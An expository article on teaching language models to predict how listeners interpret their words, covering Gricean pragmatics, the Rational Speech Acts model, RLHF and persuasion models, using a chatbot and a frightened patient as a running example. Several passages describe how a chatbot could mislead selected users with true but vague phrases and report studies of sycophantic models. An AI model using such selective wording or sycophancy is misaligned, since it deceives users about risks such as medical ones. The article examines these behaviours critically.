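# Training language models to anticipate how a listener will interpret their words

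## What it means to model a listener

A speaker models a listener by predicting how that person will take a sentence before saying it. People do this all the time, mostly without noticing, and philosophers and psychologists have studied how for more than half a century. AI researchers now try to train the same ability into large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The language model is then the speaker, and the user is the listener. A *listener model* is any component or learned ability that predicts what a listener will believe, feel, say or do after an utterance.

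Two users might paste the same scan report into a chatbot. The report mentions a small spot, and the chatbot tells each user that the spot is "worth checking". One user is calm and takes this to mean that the check is routine and not urgent. The other is already frightened and takes it as bad news, gently put. If most spots of this kind are harmless, a few are not, and only a follow-up scan can distinguish them, then each user has formed a false belief from the same true sentence.

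### One sentence, two messages

The literal meaning of calling a spot "worth checking" is that a check would be worthwhile, which leaves open how likely the spot is to be dangerous. The intended meaning is what the speaker wants to get across, such as "book the scan this month, and don't panic in the meantime". The interpretation is whatever the listener concludes. Pragmatics, the study of how people get from the words to the message, deals with the differences between these three.

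Much of the field descends from lectures that the philosopher H. P. Grice gave in 1967. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, imagined someone asking how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank. The other person replies that he's doing quite well, he likes his colleagues, and he hasn't been to prison yet. The listener may well infer that the friend is the sort of person who might steal, though the speaker didn't say so. Grice called this kind of inference an *implicature*.

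Grice's explanation starts from the idea that people treat conversation as cooperative and expect each other to follow certain maxims. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Under Quality, they shouldn't say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant, and under Manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly. When a remark would otherwise break a maxim, the listener looks for something the speaker must believe for the remark to be cooperative. For example, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply is relevant only if the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver infers that it may.

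The same reasoning can lead two users to opposite conclusions about "worth checking". The calm user concludes that there is no danger, because a cooperative speaker would have mentioned it. The frightened user concludes that the spot isn't harmless, because a cooperative speaker would have said so if it were. Both users are applying the maxim of Quantity reasonably. Grice accepted that an implicature is indeterminate when several explanations would each make the remark cooperative.

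A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause, such as "and I'd say that about any spot this size", but adding too much can backfire. Grice pointed out that someone who volunteers an answer, then says how certain it is, then gives all the evidence for it, may make the listener doubt that it's so certain. A paragraph of reassurance could plausibly alarm the frightened user more than a single sentence would.

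*Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) provides decent evidence that people split in roughly this way. In the study, 810 adults in France imagined their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in the population. Asked why the doctor had said "possibly", 60% thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, against 17.4% for insomnia. Participants who heard tact about deafness put the doctor's real estimate of its likelihood at 74% on average, while those who heard honest uncertainty put it at 55%. Among the 295 people who heard uncertainty in both cases, the estimates for the two conditions were practically equal. The doctor was imaginary, and participants were not assigned to a reading, so the study doesn't prove that hearing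 tact causes the higher estimate. Still, the participants who heard tact made very nearly the same inference as the frightened user.

This may not be a good inference. In *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news*, Clelland and Haigh had volunteers with no background in health care play a specialist and write a letter giving a diagnosis, either to the patient or to the patient's family doctor. Letters to patients were longer and contained more words like "unfortunately", but no more hedges like "possibly". If real doctors write the same way, which is far from certain, a patient who takes "possibly" for politeness will often be wrong.

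Fear also changes how people interpret words, though by less than the example suggests. *Negative interpretation of ambiguous bodily symptoms among illness-anxious individuals* (Elhamiasl, Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 students who had symptoms of illness anxiety, meaning dysfunctional worry about serious disease, with 29 who did not. Each student completed 16 ambiguous scenarios with either a threatening word or a safe one. The anxious students chose the threatening word 10.4 times on average. The others still chose it 8 times, or in half the scenarios, so the perfectly calm user is a simplification.

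Listeners sometimes misunderstand the literal meaning of words, before implicature is involved, and a useful listener model would have to account for this too. *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases* (Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 215 adults without medical training at the Minnesota State Fair. Only 21% knew that "impressive" X-ray findings are bad news, and 41% knew that a "grossly intact" neurological exam is good news. More people connected an "occult infection" with a curse than knew that it means a hidden infection. They were misled because medicine uses ordinary words in its own senses. *The TouCAN Codebook*, a scheme for classifying misunderstandings between doctors and patients, labels this problem separately from technical jargon. Such misunderstandings can also be upsetting. *Divided by a lack of common language?*, a study of how health professionals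 talk about back pain, found that lay people gave common terms negative meanings the professionals had not intended.

On Grice's account, as *Saying, meaning, and implicating* explains it, to mean something is to have an intention that you want the hearer to recognise. It is far from obvious that a language model has such intentions. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) argues that Gricean theories rest on assumptions specific to humans and fit predictive systems badly, and he prefers probabilistic theories of communication. This is a fair objection to talk of what a chatbot "means", but it matters much less for modelling the listener. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) observes that users often interpret a model's output as they would a person's, applying the same maxims. They will therefore draw implicatures whether or not the model intended any. For a chatbot, "intended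 meaning" can simply stand for what the reply should convey, given the facts.

### What the speaker has to go on

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and feelings to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. A system needs it to work out that a user is frightened. Choosing different words because of that fear is *applied* theory of mind, and a system could recognise the fear without adjusting its words.

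Fitting an utterance to what a particular listener knows and needs is called audience design, and listeners count on it. In an experiment described in Clark and Murphy's *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* (1982), a researcher showed Stanford students a photograph of President Reagan standing next to his budget director, David Stockman, whose face was much less familiar. When asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", the students answered that it was Reagan. When asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", nearly everyone took the question to be about Stockman, and only two people out of 20 thought of Reagan. Both questions said "this man", but the students assumed that the researcher had worded each one so that they could work out whom he meant. The frightened user similarly assumes that the chatbot chose the words "worth checking" for her. If it gives everyone the same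 phrase, she is looking for meaning in a choice it didn't make.

To choose words well, a speaker needs to know what is already common ground, meaning what both parties know and know that they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the need to know that knowledge is shared with an example about emails. Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town tomorrow. Both men now know this, but neither knows that the other does. If she instead sends one email addressed to both, her visit becomes common ground.

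Clark and Murphy say that common ground comes from belonging to the same community, experiencing something together, and taking part in the same conversation. A text chatbot has the conversation and some guesses about the user's community, but it has shared no experiences with the user outside the conversation. If the frightened user's mother died of cancer and the user hasn't mentioned it, she is reading "worth checking" in light of a death the chatbot doesn't know about.

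### Four things to predict

Even a perfect listener model has to predict something specific about the user. It could predict the belief she forms (how likely she now thinks it is that the spot is dangerous), her reply (what she will type next), her approval (whether she will rate this answer above another one) or her feelings (whether she will be calmer or more afraid). People often group these under headings like "how the user responds", but the best wording can depend on which one the model predicts.

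For the frightened user, the best wording depends on which reaction the chatbot is meant to produce. "It's nothing to worry about" would probably get the most approval and make her feel best, at least for tonight, but it leaves her with a false belief and perhaps without a follow-up scan. "Most spots like this are harmless, a few aren't, and the scan is how you find out" would give her the most accurate belief, though she may well like it less. This explicit wording also looks best if the goal is for her to reply "OK, I'll book it". If the goal is another message of any kind, "worth checking" might do better, since its vagueness would bring her back with more questions.

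That case is made up, but approval and accurate belief do seem to diverge in practice. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on human feedback were worse calibrated than the models they started from, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less well. The earlier researchers attributed this to feedback data that penalise hedging. A model that predicts approval well will learn to sound sure if raters mark down "I'm not sure".

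A listener model can still usefully predict approval or feelings. A speaker needs both a listener model and a rule for using its predictions. A chatbot could predict approval in order to catch cases where the most pleasing answer is false. Feelings also matter in their own right. Ferreira (2019), in *A Mechanistic Framework for Explaining Audience Design in Language Production*, gives the example of a professor who has to turn down an applicant to her doctoral program. She first thinks of saying "scores are too low", but predicts that this would hurt his feelings and moves towards something like "not a good fit". That is kind, but the applicant may never learn that his scores were the problem.

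### Written out or built in

The professor in that example deliberately drafts a wording, predicts its effect on this particular person, and revises it. Ferreira contrasts this with audience design based on learned habit. A more experienced professor would use "not a good fit" straight away, without imagining the applicant's reaction. Habit is quick, but it can respond only to what the speaker has in mind before starting the sentence. Trying out a wording takes time and effort, but it catches problems in the wording itself.

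Language models have loose counterparts to both explicit and implicit listener models. Someone could point to an explicit listener model. It might be a passage of hidden reasoning, which is text the model generates before its reply and the user doesn't see ("she is frightened, so 'worth checking' will sound like a euphemism"). It might also be a separate module, such as a second model that scores candidate replies. An implicit listener model exists only in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the language model produces the better wording without a separate step of reasoning about the listener.

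A developer can check an explicit prediction by reading it and comparing it with what the user came to believe, although hidden reasoning may not faithfully record what produced the reply. If the prediction is implicit, the developer has to infer it from the model's behaviour or look for it in the weights.

The two can also be stages of one process. In the method of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, a separate listener model judges during training whether it would accept each of the speaker's answers as correct. After training, the speaker answers without the listener model, and whatever it has learned about listeners is stored in its weights.

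### Predicting an interpretation and detecting a state

So far the example has assumed that one user is calm and the other frightened. A real chatbot has to detect this from the user's messages. That is a separate task from predicting an interpretation, which means using the user's state and a candidate sentence to work out what the user will conclude. A system could detect the fear in the frightened user's first message and still send "worth checking" because it can't predict how frightened people read that phrase. It could also predict this correctly but mistake a terse, frightened user for a calm one.

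Detecting which listeners are anxious may be the harder part of the task. Elhamiasl and colleagues used the words students chose in the ambiguous scenarios to classify 72.4% of the anxious students and 69% of the others correctly, where chance would give 50%. Using questionnaires that asked directly about fears and beliefs, they classified 89.7% of each group correctly. The results for both methods are probably inflated, since the researchers derived the sorting rules from the same 58 students. Still, a chatbot might sometimes need to ask the listener directly.

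Another option is to pick wording that works without detecting the user's mood. "Most are harmless, a few aren't" leaves less open to interpretation than "worth checking" does, so the user's mood matters less. Plain wording helped in the survey by Gotlieb and colleagues, where 186 of the 215 adults understood "your blood culture was negative" and 208 understood a sentence telling them that they did not have an infection in their blood. But some users need the next step first and the odds later, and the chatbot still has to detect which ones.

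### How a language model could learn this

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The collection is full of people reacting to each other, so the model can learn a good deal about how people respond to remarks. But as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out, the model gets no feedback at this stage on how listeners interpret its own words.

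Next, developers usually train the model on example responses so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. They may then use preference optimisation, in which they take pairs of responses to the same message, mark one as better, and adjust the model to favour it. Or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, some procedure gives each a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Working with real users is slow and expensive, and nobody should experiment on frightened people, so researchers often use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person.

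Whoever marks the better response, or writes the scoring procedure, decides which of the four targets the model learns to serve. Raters who mark the answer they like best train the model to win approval. A procedure that checks the listener's resulting belief against the truth trains it to produce accurate beliefs. A simulated user is itself a listener model, with its own errors. If it doesn't interpret "worth checking" the way a frightened person does, the speaker will learn to talk to the simulation rather than to that person.

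Two questions remain for the evidence. The first is whether training models to predict how listeners will interpret their words makes sensitive conversations safer. These are conversations in which wording can do serious harm, such as talk of suicide, delusions, abuse or frightening medical news. The second is whether the same skill makes it easier to manipulate people, which roughly means influencing them by exploiting a weakness or hiding the aim. A chatbot that can predict that "nothing to worry about" will soothe the frightened user and keep her away from the scan could use that prediction to avoid the phrase or to choose it deliberately.

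## Formal theory: choosing words by simulating the listener

The calm user and the frightened user each had good reason to interpret "worth checking" as they did. A formal theory can also calculate how much the phrase should change each user's beliefs. The best-known such theory is the Rational Speech Acts framework (RSA), a family of probability models in which speakers and listeners reason about each other. The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published the basic model in 2012.

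### Three layers of reasoning

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build the model up from a literal listener, L₀, who knows what words mean and nothing else about conversation. Write m for the state of the world, u for the utterance, and P(m) for the listener's prior, meaning how likely she thought each state was before she heard anything. Then:

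L₀(m | u) ∝ truth(u, m) × P(m)

Here truth(u, m) is 1 if the sentence is true in that state and 0 if it isn't. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so you compute the right-hand side for every state, then scale the results to add up to 1. The literal listener rules out the states in which the sentence would be false and keeps her old odds among the rest.

The speaker, S₁, knows the true state and chooses words by simulating the literal listener:

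S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(m | u) − cost(u)])

The part in square brackets is the utterance's utility, which rises with the probability that the literal listener gives to the true state and falls with a penalty on the utterance, for instance for its length. The number α sets how strongly the speaker favors more useful utterances. When α is near zero, the speaker picks almost at random among the true sentences, and when it is high, the speaker nearly always picks the most useful one. With α = 1 and no penalties, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the speaker uses each phrase in proportion to L₀(m | u). The speaker never utters a false sentence, because the literal listener would then give the true state zero probability.

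On top sits the pragmatic listener, L₁, who works out how likely the speaker would have been to choose these words in each state:

L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

In Frank and Goodman's original example, a speaker can use only one word to refer to a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. If the speaker says "blue", the literal listener assigns a 50% probability to each blue object. The pragmatic listener assigns 60% to the blue square, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". This calculation formalizes Grice's reasoning about Quantity. Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula splits into factors for truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's Quality, Quantity and Manner.

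### One phrase, two priors

Suppose the spot on the scan is either harmless or serious, and the speaker knows which. The speaker has three phrases to choose from. "Probably nothing" is true only if the spot is harmless, "needs checking this week" is true only if it's serious, and "worth checking" is true either way. Let α be 1 and ignore costs.

The calm user starts out 70% sure that the spot is harmless. If she took "worth checking" literally, she would stay at 70%. For a harmless spot, the speaker therefore gives "probably nothing" a weight of 1 and "worth checking" a weight of 0.7, and says "worth checking" with probability 0.7/1.7, or 0.41. For a serious spot, the weights are 1 for "needs checking this week" and 0.3 for "worth checking", so the probability is 0.3/1.3, or 0.23. As a pragmatic listener, she multiplies each probability by her prior for that kind of spot and gets 0.288 for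 harmless and 0.069 for serious. After scaling these to sum to 1, she is 81% sure that the spot is harmless.

The frightened user starts at 20%, and the same steps take her the other way.

| | Calm user | Frightened user |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the spot is harmless, before | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Chance of "worth checking" if harmless | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Chance of "worth checking" if serious | 0.23 | 0.44 |
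| Belief that the spot is harmless, after | 0.81 | 0.09 |

She ends up 91% sure that the spot is serious. The two users were 50 percentage points apart before the phrase and are 72 points apart after it, although its literal meaning gives neither of them any information.

The exact figures shouldn't be given much weight because they change with α and the number of rounds, though the direction stays the same. Raising α to 4 brings the calm user's figure to 98%. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) describes speakers and listeners who can repeat the cycle without limit, and one more round at α = 1 brings her figure to 87%.

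The users' beliefs shift in this example only because we assume that the speaker knows the listener's prior and that the listener takes this for granted. The frightened user in effect reasons, "They know I'm already expecting the worst, so if it were harmless they would have said so plainly." If the users instead thought the speaker was addressing a stranger who thought both kinds of spot equally likely, "worth checking" would be equally likely for either kind, and the users would stay at 70% and 20%. Scontras and colleagues give the literal listener even odds by default, so the polarising version needs the stronger assumption that the speaker knows the listener's prior. People do assume this about each other, as Clark and Murphy's students did when they took "this man" as a phrase chosen for them. The assumption is often wrong with a chatbot, since the frightened user may have told it nothing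 about her fear.

In the example, the speaker also knows exactly what the spot is. An extension of RSA drops this assumption. Scontras and colleagues illustrate it with a speaker who finds an empty plate with pizza crumbs on John's desk and says that John ate "some of the pizza". A listener who knows that the speaker never saw the pizza box has little reason to infer that John left some. Similarly, a chatbot that has read only the scan report can't tell whether the spot is harmless or serious, so "worth checking" is the only one of the three phrases it can honestly use. A user who understood this would infer nothing from the choice. So a chatbot might do more good by adding "nobody can tell from this scan" than by looking for a better synonym for "worth checking".

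### Misleading with the truth

Now suppose the spot is serious and the speaker cares only about keeping the calm user calm. If the speaker said "Needs checking this week," her belief that the spot is harmless would drop to 0%. "Probably nothing" would raise it to 100% but is false. "Worth checking" is true, yet it raises her belief from 70% to 81%, further from the truth.

*Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) defines deception as trying to make someone believe something that the deceiver thinks is false, even if the sentence doesn't literally state it. In its example, Bob asks where Jim is, and Alice answers that she saw him in the cafeteria. Her answer is true, but it suggests that Jim is still there, and she saw him leave.

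Whether the phrase misleads depends on the listener. Telling the frightened user that the same serious spot is "worth checking" raises her belief that it is serious from 80% to 91%. A speaker with a good listener model can therefore use the phrase with the people it will mislead and speak plainly to everyone else, and a fact-checker who checks each sentence separately will find nothing wrong.

A computer simulation suggests that the effect can build up over a long conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a "factual" sycophantic bot that selects, from several true pieces of data, the one that most supports what the simulated user already believes. Such bots sent fewer users into delusional spirals than bots that could make things up. But the rate of catastrophic spirals still rose as the bot became more sycophantic, and the rise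 was significant even at a sycophancy setting of 0.1. The simulated users were naive about the bot, and real people may be more or less suspicious.

### Kindness and self-presentation

Speakers are often vague for decent reasons, and basic RSA has no room for them. As *The alignment model of indirect communication* points out, its speaker has no goal except to signal the intended meaning efficiently. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, added two more goals, so that the utility of an utterance becomes a weighted sum:

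U = ω(inform) × U(inform) + ω(kind) × U(kind) + ω(present) × U(present) − cost

U(inform) is the log probability that the listener infers the true state, much as before. U(kind) is how good the listener will think things are, on average, after hearing the words. U(present) is the log probability that the listener will think the speaker has a particular mix of honesty and kindness. The weights ω set how much each goal counts.

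In this model, kindness doesn't depend on the truth. Calling a poem "amazing" scores the same for kindness whether the poem is wonderful or dreadful. In the example of the serious spot and the calm user, a speaker who values informing but values kindness more can therefore choose a misleading phrase. Suppose "harmless" has a value of 1 and "serious" a value of 0, self-presentation is left out, and the speaker simulates a literal listener. "Needs checking this week" scores zero for informing (the logarithm of 1) and zero for kindness. "Worth checking" scores −1.2 for informing and 0.7 for kindness. The speaker prefers this vaguer, misleading phrase when the weight on informing is below about 0.37, with the rest on kindness. The speaker never chooses "Probably nothing" while informing has any weight, because its score for informing is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity.

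Much of this comes from a narrow idea of kindness. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a social utility that included future effects could help explain why it is often nice to be informative. If kindness were measured by how the user will feel in a year, it would count in favour of the scan.

To test the model, researchers asked 202 people in the United States to imagine scenes such as Bob asking Ann how his poem was. Each scene gave Ann's real opinion, from zero to three hearts, and her goal, which was to be informative, to be kind, or both. Participants then built her reply from "It was" or "It wasn't" and one of the words "terrible", "bad", "good" and "amazing". When Ann disliked the poem and wanted to be both informative and kind, participants leaned towards replies like "It wasn't terrible". In the model, such replies are a form of self-presentation. Ann can't be both fully honest and fully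 kind about a poem she dislikes, but she can show that she cares about both.

The full model accounted for 97% of the variation in people's choices, but a version without kindness accounted for 96%, so this measure barely distinguishes them. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison that penalises extra flexibility, in which the full model explained the data at least 50,000 times better than its nearest rival. Only the full model reproduced people's strong preference for saying "wasn't terrible" about the worst poems. Self-presentation got a surprisingly large weight whatever Ann's goal was, 0.62 even when she only wanted to be informative. But Yoon and colleagues inferred this weight from participants' choices and never mentioned self-presentation to them. Participants also had only eight replies to choose from, whereas someone talking to a real poet could, for example, praise a particular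 metaphor.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave language models the same kind of scene and fitted the same equations to their choices. They first tested systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that newer models have since replaced. With no instructions about goals, the versions that reasoned before answering presented themselves as more interested in informing than the versions that answered without reasoning. Prompts to be informative or kind shifted the models' weights in the expected directions, but much more sharply than the same goals shifted people's.

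When prompted to make someone feel good rather than to inform them, the models put less weight on informing and more on self-presentation, while the weight on actual kindness stayed low. Murthy and colleagues had proposed this pattern as a signature of sycophancy, and it was strongest when the models were allowed a small amount of reasoning. If that's right, a little hidden reasoning about the listener can make a model better at seeming kind without making it kinder. The obvious check would be to try the method on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic, which they had not yet done.

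They also tracked two smaller open models, Qwen and Llama, during training on human or synthetic preferences. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model appeared to matter more than the feedback data or the training algorithm, so a developer can't assume that training on new ratings will remove a model's earlier behavior.

The fitted weights warrant some caution. On held-out data from the commercial systems, the fitted parameters had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. That is clearly better than chance, but a model can achieve such a fit without describing how the choices came about. The language models also chose from a multiple-choice list. When Murthy and colleagues tried open-ended replies, smaller models had trouble generating alternatives that covered the full range from bad to good.

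### The listener inside human feedback

An RSA speaker compares every available utterance, which is easy with three phrases and hopeless with everything a chatbot could write. Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, describes a speaker with limited computing power who gets around this by combining two parts:

S(u | z, c) ∝ S_base(u | z, c) × L_ToM(z | u, c)

Here z is what the speaker intends to convey and c is the context. The base speaker, S_base, generates fluent and likely things to say. The listener model, L_ToM (for "theory of mind"), scores each one by the probability that the listener will recover z.

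A made-up example shows how the base speaker and the listener model interact. Suppose the chatbot should convey that the spot is probably harmless but needs a scan. The base speaker assigns a probability of 0.6 to "worth checking", 0.3 to "nothing to worry about", and 0.1 to "most are harmless, a few aren't, and the scan is how you find out". The listener model estimates that the frightened user would get the right message from these with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the two probabilities for each message and rescaling gives "worth checking" 50% and the explicit sentence 37.5%, so the base speaker's bias toward "worth checking" outweighs the listener model's correct estimate that the explicit sentence would be better understood.

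Nguyen lists three ways for such a speaker to fail. The base speaker may give too little probability to the best sentence, the listener model may not match the real listener, or the search may be too slow or inaccurate to find the best sentence even when both parts are good. To check whether the listener model is at fault, Nguyen recommends having a person rank the model's own candidate replies. If the person's favourites do much better than the model's, the model could already produce good wording but didn't select it. Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *CRAFT*, extend the equation to several speakers with one listener and find another way to fail, in which each speaker is clear but together they leave out something the listener needs.

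Researchers have built explicit versions of this design, including the system in *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), where RSA improved the clues that language models gave in a guessing game. Nguyen's more surprising claim is that ordinary chatbots already contain one, because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a *reward model*, which developers train to predict which of two responses people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to maximise

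average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets how much it counts. Without this penalty, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain, the best strategy would be to put all the probability on whatever single text scores highest. With the penalty, the ideal result is

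new probability of u ∝ original probability of u × exp(reward(u) / β)

To see why, write π for the new model, π₀ for the original, r for the reward and E for an average over the new model's outputs. The objective is E[r] − β E[log(π/π₀)], which equals −β E[log(π / (π₀ × exp(r/β)))]. Apart from a constant, this is −β times the distance between π and the product π₀ × exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to 1. The distance is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the objective is highest when π equals the rescaled product.

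This has the same form as Nguyen's equation, with the original model as the base speaker and the exponentiated reward in place of the listener. If the reward model scores "nothing to worry about" one point higher than the explicit sentence and β is 0.5, training that reaches the optimum multiplies the odds of the soothing phrase over the explicit one by e², or about 7.4.

A reward model only partly models a listener, though. L₁ assigns a probability to each possible state, so you can look up what it would conclude from any phrase, but a reward model gives only one number. Nguyen compares a full listener model to a table with a row for every intention and a column for every utterance. The reward model has only the row for the target intention, so it can't describe what else the user might infer. A summary that scores six out of ten may need to be shorter, more faithful, or both, and the score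 doesn't show which. Nguyen adds that the language model may learn to reason about such things in other ways, for example from records of human thought in its training text.

The reward model also predicts only a person's immediate judgement, so it has no information about whether the user books the scan. The person judging is usually a paid rater rather than the user. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between raters of about 70%, so raters often disagree about which response is better. Averaging their judgements gives a listener who is neither calm nor frightened. RLHF therefore contains a listener model in a formal sense, but it models what raters approve of, and the mathematics doesn't tie their approval to what the user ends up believing.

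### When the listener knows the speaker's aims

"Worth checking" misled the calm user only because she assumed the speaker was trying to inform her. If she had known that the speaker would say only true things but cared only about keeping her calm, she would have taken anything less reassuring than "probably nothing" as a sign that her spot was serious, because such a speaker would say "probably nothing" about every harmless spot.

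Economists have studied this situation since Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, talk is "cheap", meaning that the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it, but each side knows what the other wants. If a speaker wants the listener calm whatever the facts, he will always say something soothing. A listener who understands this ignores what he says, so she isn't fooled but learns nothing.

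When the conflict is smaller, the speaker can convey some information. In one example, the urgency of a spot is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The user wants to worry exactly as much as the urgency warrants, and the speaker wants her to worry 0.1 less. If both judge outcomes by the square of the error, so that large errors matter disproportionately, the speaker can credibly convey only whether the urgency is above or below 0.7. The user then worries at a level of 0.85 or 0.35, respectively. At the boundary, the speaker would like her to worry at 0.6, which is equally far from both levels, so the speaker has no reason to misreport. A finer report would tempt the speaker to understate the urgency, and the user would discount it. Once the gap between the worry each wants reaches 0.25, the speaker can't credibly convey any information.

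Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) also lets the speaker commit in advance to a rule, known to the listener, for what to say in each state. Suppose that 100 frightened users each correctly believe there is a 20% chance that their spot is harmless, and each will stop panicking if the chance reaches 50%. A fully honest speaker calms only the 20 whose spots are harmless. If the speaker instead commits to sending a reassuring reply to everyone with a harmless spot and to a quarter of those with serious ones, 40 people get the reply. Half of them have harmless spots, so each correctly concludes that the chance is 50% and calms down. This doubles the number of calm users without giving anyone an inaccurate probability, but 20 of the calm users have serious spots.

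A deployed chatbot fits neither model well. Training fixes its habits before the conversation starts, which resembles commitment, but users haven't seen the rule it follows. They also may not know what the developer rewarded, in which case they can't discount the chatbot's words as Crawford and Sobel's listener would. In both models the listener is protected from false beliefs because she understands the speaker. A user who expects a chatbot to inform her, when training has rewarded it for pleasing her, lacks that protection. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces chatbots that exploit this.

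### Whether real listeners reason this way

These equations don't establish that people interpret words as the modelled listeners do. Scontras and colleagues describe RSA as an account of the problem that speakers and listeners face, and explicitly not as a model of mental processing. A good fit to people's answers therefore doesn't mean that anyone simulates a speaker who simulates a listener. Researchers also usually estimate α from the data they are trying to explain, which makes a good fit somewhat easier to get.

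A more serious problem is that the prediction depends on the list of things the speaker could have said. In the scan example, removing only "needs checking this week" from the list makes "worth checking" the only true phrase for a serious spot. Hearing it then lowers the calm user's belief that her spot is harmless from 70% to 49%, whereas with all three phrases it raised that belief to 81%. Scontras and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way of choosing the alternatives, and a user talking to a chatbot could have almost any alternatives in mind.

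Listeners can also revise their prior beliefs about the world when they interpret an utterance. In one study that Scontras and colleagues describe, people read that someone threw 15 marbles into a pool and that "some of the marbles sank". Nearly everyone expects all marbles to sink, but readers still inferred that some hadn't. The proposed explanation is that they decided the pool must be unusual. A calm user told that her spot is "worth checking" might likewise decide that her case is unusual and become more worried.

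A model can predict a listener's conclusion correctly but for the wrong reason. In the scan example, the frightened user assumes that the speaker knows her fears. The people in Bonnefon and Villejoubert's study who took "possibly" as tact assumed instead that the doctor was softening bad news, and the polite-speech model describes them better. Both assumptions lead to the conclusion "it's serious", but a chatbot would need to correct them differently. A user who thinks the chatbot knows her fears needs to hear that it would give anyone this answer. If she suspects tact, she needs a reason to believe that it isn't being tactful, and saying "I'm not just being nice" may not be enough.

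People also differ in how much of this reasoning they do, so a single value of α would not fit all users. Mayn's doctoral dissertation uses reference games like the one with the blue square to investigate the cognitive factors behind these differences. Nearly all of this work concerns people listening to other people. According to research that Gvoždiak reviews, users recognise AI as a machine but often perceive it through human-like attributes such as voice. It's therefore unclear what kind of speaker users simulate when a chatbot calls a spot "worth checking", or whether they simulate one at all.

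## Experiments in which speakers describe things to a partner

Researchers often use a *reference game* to test whether real listeners understand a speaker. The speaker and a partner look at the same set of objects, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The partner has to use the speaker's description to pick it out. Researchers can then judge the description by whether the partner picked the right object, without relying on the partner's opinion of how clear it was.

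Reference games are good at measuring whether a listener knows which thing the speaker is talking about. Suppose the frightened user's scan shows three spots and the chatbot mentions "the one nearest the top". If she points to the right spot, the chatbot wins the game, even if she has no idea whether the spot is dangerous or the description terrified her. A wrong pick usually has no consequences for the players. The right answer is also always among the objects shown, whereas no list contains everything a person might take "worth checking" to mean.

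### Adapting to a partner

In 1987, Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark published a study of conversations between experts and novices, in which people described postcards of New York scenes to a partner. According to Wu and Cai's *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), speakers used bare place names once they believed their partner was a fellow New Yorker, and fuller descriptions when they believed otherwise. A place name is quick to say but doesn't help someone who has never heard it, so speakers had to predict what their partner knew.

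Speakers' beliefs about a partner can change the words they use. In experiments that Wu and Cai review, people reused a computer's words more often when the researchers presented it as a basic system than when they presented it as an advanced one, even though the two systems behaved identically. In another experiment, people who knew two dialects said "apartment" rather than "flat" more often to a partner who sounded American. When two partners with different dialects took turns, speakers chose the word that suited whoever was listening.

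Speakers also adapt as a conversation goes on. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, describe a pair who needed 54 words and six turns to settle on one abstract figure. They needed only 11 words by the third trial and four by the sixth. In an example from *Creating a communication system from scratch*, "Looks like a Martini glass with legs on each side" shrinks to "Martini". Psychologists call partners' agreement on how to describe something a conceptual pact.

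A short description that suits one listener may fail with another. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark in which some people matched pictures while talking with a partner and others only overheard the conversation. The partners matched the pictures almost perfectly. The overhearers heard every word but couldn't ask questions, and they got about 80% right in the first round and 90% by the fourth. People who started listening in the third round got only 68–73%, even though they could stop and restart the recording. So some of the success that seems to come from the speaker's wording actually comes from the partner's ability to ask questions. Chatbot users can ask questions too, but they have no reason to if they mistakenly think they have understood.

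### First draft or later correction

Psychologists disagree about whether speakers design a sentence for the listener from the start or plan it from their own point of view and fix it afterwards.

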